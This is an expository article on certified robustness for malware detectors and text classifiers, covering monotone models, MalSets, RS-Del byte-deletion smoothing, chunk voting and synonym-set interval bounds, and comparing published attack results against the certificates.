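A hardened detector can resist every attack in a test and still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate proves that no change in a stated set alters the classifier's output on a given input. If the set contains everything a real attacker can do to that input, no real attack on it works. The proof does not cover changes outside the set, so certified accuracy can overstate robustness if an attacker can make such changes. Including impossible changes in the set does not invalidate the proof, but it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

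### Monotone detectors

Many attacks on malware detectors only add material. A monotone detector has a malware score f that never falls when a feature rises:

if x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

An additive attack cannot make a monotone classifier f miss a sample it already detects. Adding features turns x into an x′ with x_i ≤ x′_i for every i, so f(x′) ≥ f(x). If f(x) is above the detection threshold, f(x′) is too.

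A monotonic classifier's guarantee holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the model, but it requires features that attackers can raise and not lower. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) checked 13 categories of Windows program features against this requirement. They kept imported functions and file operations, because malware authors can easily add these but may break the program by removing them. They dropped internet addresses and header metadata, which are easy to change in any direction. They also reversed some features. For example, anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but a malware author should find it hard to get one from a trusted company, so the feature equals 1 when the signature is missing.

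That last judgment may be too optimistic. Microsoft reports that some malware authors impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and its monotone detectors don't use signatures. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with a clean record, which makes this harder, but an attacker who obtained such a signature would lower a feature's value, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

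Features that measure proportions do not qualify either. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that histograms are usually not monotone. If 4 of a program's 10 function calls are suspicious, adding 30 harmless calls lowers the suspicious share from 40% to 10%.

The constraint also has to apply to the final score. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* describes a faulty version of MalConv that had no negative weights but used softmax, which compares an output for malware with one for harmless files. Added bytes could raise the harmless output more than the malware output, which would lower the final malware score.

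Incer and colleagues tested their detector on programs that appeared just after the training period. With about 1% false alarms, it caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector using all the features. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It results from both dropping features and adding the monotone constraint, and they did not measure the two effects separately.

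Flagging any file that either detector flags recovers most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, so additive attacks could still hide the 17% that only the ordinary detector caught. Microsoft has run monotone detectors alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus product since late 2018. Microsoft says they catch less malware overall but stop some attacks that the ordinary detectors miss. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to logs of running programs, where a new line can only raise the malware score.

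### How MalSets limits the cost

Herzog and colleagues developed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps that changes how a neural network combines features. The first layer of an ordinary network gives each feature a vector and adds up the vectors of all the features in an app. Suppose one entry of the sum indicates malware, a malicious feature contributes 3 to it, and each of several harmless features contributes −0.8. Four harmless features bring that entry to −0.2, which the network then sets to zero, so the evidence of malware disappears even though the malicious feature is still in the app.

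MalSets takes the maximum of each entry instead of the sum. The maximum of 3 and any number of values of −0.8 is 3. If r(S) is the resulting vector for an app with feature set S, and an attacker adds the features o, then

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S) in every entry.

This alone does not protect the detector, because the network's last part, the head, can give an entry a negative weight. Suppose the score is r_1 − 2r_2 and the app has r = (3, 1), which gives a score of 1. Adding a harmless feature that raises r_2 to 2 lowers the score to −1. When Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with the maximum but left the head unrestricted, a white-box attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. MalSets therefore allows no negative weights in the head, which makes the score monotone.

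The table shows results over 30 months of new apps. The F1 scores are for unmodified apps, and the attack is Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box method.

| Detector | Monotone | F1 score | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network (DeepDrebin) | No | 37.5 | 100 |
| The same network without negative weights | Yes | 13.1 | 0 |
| Boosted decision trees | No | 38.1 | 100 |
| Monotone boosted trees, as in Incer and colleagues' work | Yes | 23.9 | 0 |
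| Maximum with unrestricted head | No | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| MalSets | Yes | 38.4 | 0 |

The guarantee still lowers MalSets's score, which is almost 10 points below that of the version with an unrestricted head. But MalSets loses less than the other monotone detectors, partly because it can use every text string that the feature extractor finds, including strings that first appear after training. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all strings.

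MalSets resisted all five attack families: two random strategies, EvadeDroid, AdvDroidZero and the white-box attack. The proof implies this result, so the experiment mainly checks that the researchers implemented the detector correctly. They did not rebuild the attacked apps, but that matters less than in an ordinary test because the proof covers every modified app that keeps all its original features.

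The guarantee does not cover removing or hiding features. Scano and colleagues' DroidBreaker uses obfuscation to hide features, and Herzog and colleagues did not test it. Hiding a function call can require adding other calls, which can only raise a monotone detector's score. Nobody has shown whether they would raise it enough to offset the drop from hiding the original call.

### Randomly deleting bytes

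Detectors that read raw bytes don't rely on features that attackers can add but not remove. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) protects these detectors with randomized smoothing. It makes 1,000 copies of a file, deleting each byte with probability p, then classifies each copy with MalConv and outputs the majority label.

Let μ be the probability that MalConv labels a copy malicious, and suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the copy is the same as one made from the original file. All other copies together have a probability of 1 − pʳ. Even if MalConv labels every one of those benign after the attack, the new probability μ′ satisfies

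μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ).

Huang and colleagues prove this bound for any mixture of r byte insertions, deletions and replacements. The classifier still labels the file "malicious" as long as the right-hand side is at least 1/2. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, pʳ must be at least 0.55, so the certificate covers up to 119 byte edits. Calculating μ exactly is infeasible for a file of realistic size, so they estimate a lower limit from 4,000 more copies, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

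Even if MalConv labels every copy malicious, the certificate at this deletion rate cannot exceed 138 bytes. The median certificate in the experiments was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Deleting 99.9% of bytes raised the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy on unmodified files from 96.5% to 83.7%. Another version flagged a file if at least 1% of its copies were labeled malicious, with MalConv adjusted to keep the false alarm rate at 0.5%. Its median certificate for malware was 582 bytes.

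The next table compares these certificates with the sizes of real attacks. The success rates are for one of two collections of files, with a deletion rate of 97%.

| Attack | Median edit | Success, ordinary MalConv (%) | Success, RS-Del (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6 | 0 |
| DOS header | 58 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Moved code, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| Bytes in gaps and overlay, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9 | 85.3 |
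| GAMMA | 2.10 MB | 99.2 | 54.1 |

A certificate of 137 bytes covers the two header attacks, but these almost never worked against the undefended model. GAMMA's median edit is about 15,000 times larger than the certificate covers. The 54.1% result from running GAMMA directly against RS-Del overstates the defense's robustness, because GAMMA searched less effectively there than against ordinary MalConv. When Huang and colleagues gave RS-Del the files that GAMMA had optimized against MalConv, 99.6% evaded it.

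### Voting over chunks

A detector can certify robustness to much larger changes by splitting the file into chunks, classifying each one separately and taking a majority vote. An attacker who changes one part of the file then affects only some of the votes. DRSM, which Saha and colleagues presented in 2024, uses this method to certify files against overwritten stretches of bytes. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks go beyond such overwriting. Gibert and colleagues extend the method to inserted bytes by padding each header and section to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion does not shift the chunks that follow.

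Let n_m be the number of chunks labelled malicious, n_b the number labelled benign, and z the chunk size. Inserting one block of p bytes cannot change a "malicious" verdict if

n_m ≥ n_b + ⌈p/z⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a file of 51,200 bytes with 100 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 80 look malicious and 20 benign. The condition allows up to 59 added chunks, or 30,208 bytes. If all 59 look benign, the vote is still 80 to 79.

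Overwriting is more damaging because each changed chunk can switch a vote from one class to the other. The condition becomes n_m ≥ n_b + 2(⌈p/z⌉ + 1), and the certificate shrinks to 29 chunks, or 14,848 bytes. Splitting an insertion into several blocks also shrinks the certificate, since the extra 1 applies to each block. With one-chunk blocks, it covers only 30 blocks, or 15,360 bytes in total.

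For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was 94.9% against a single insertion of 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50% and 43.1% at 90%. At 100% it was necessarily zero, because the attacker can then add as many benign votes as the original file has in total. Gibert and colleagues used only files of up to 1 MB, so none of them could be certified against an insertion of GAMMA's median size.

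Chunk voting therefore covers thousands of bytes, compared with hundreds for random deletion, but an attacker can easily append megabytes. GAMMA also fills the new space with material from harmless programs, which is likely to draw benign votes. Ponte and colleagues suggest this is one reason smoothing lowered the robustness score of the 100 KB network in their benchmark.

### Certificates for synonyms

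For text, a limit on the number of changed words is a poor way to define the set of allowed changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against any one-word change to "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Jia and colleagues (2019) therefore restrict the attacker to a list of synonyms for each word.

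Testing every combination of word substitutions quickly becomes impossible. A review with 20 replaceable words and three options for each has about 3.5 billion versions. Interval bounds avoid testing each version by calculating the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take.

In an invented example, a classifier represents each word by one number. The options for "riveting" have values a between 1.1 and 2.0, and those for "ride" have values b between −0.2 and 0.4. The network calculates

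- h_1 = max(0, a + b), which lies between 0.9 and 2.4
- h_2 = max(0, a − b), which lies between 0.7 and 2.2
- score = 2h_1 − 0.5h_2, which is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 0.7

If a score above 0 means "positive", the classifier labels every combination of listed synonyms positive. The bound is cautious because it combines the lowest h_1 with the highest h_2, which require different values of a. The lowest score a real combination can produce is 1.15. If the classifier required a score above 1, the method would fail to certify the review even though no listed substitution would change its label.

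The certificate holds for the listed words whether or not they are synonyms. If the list for "riveting" includes "baffling", a classifier can be certified only if it ignores a change that may reverse the opinion, so certified accuracy can reward wrong answers. This is a serious problem because most candidates in the lists that attacks use are not true synonyms. A list can also omit good synonyms, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who uses one, so certified accuracy can overstate robustness to real substitutions.

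### Edit distance on text

Certificates for edit distance also cover inserted and deleted words or characters. Huang and colleagues suggest that random deletion could be useful for language, since their proof applies to any sequence. Deleting each word with 90% probability would certify at most six edits, and the classifier would see an average of only four words in each copy of a 40-word article. An earlier method certifies robustness to chosen rules for changing text, including insertions and deletions, but Huang and colleagues note that it is practical only for small sets of rules and works only with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network.

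Even a small edit can reverse the meaning of a text, such as deleting the first letter of "never", so a small edit distance doesn't exclude such changes. Restricting the allowed edits rules out some of them but leaves the model unprotected against other edits. For example, Jones and colleagues calculate robustness exactly, but only for a fixed set of typos, and their encodings usually failed once the Charmer attack could also change the first letters of words.
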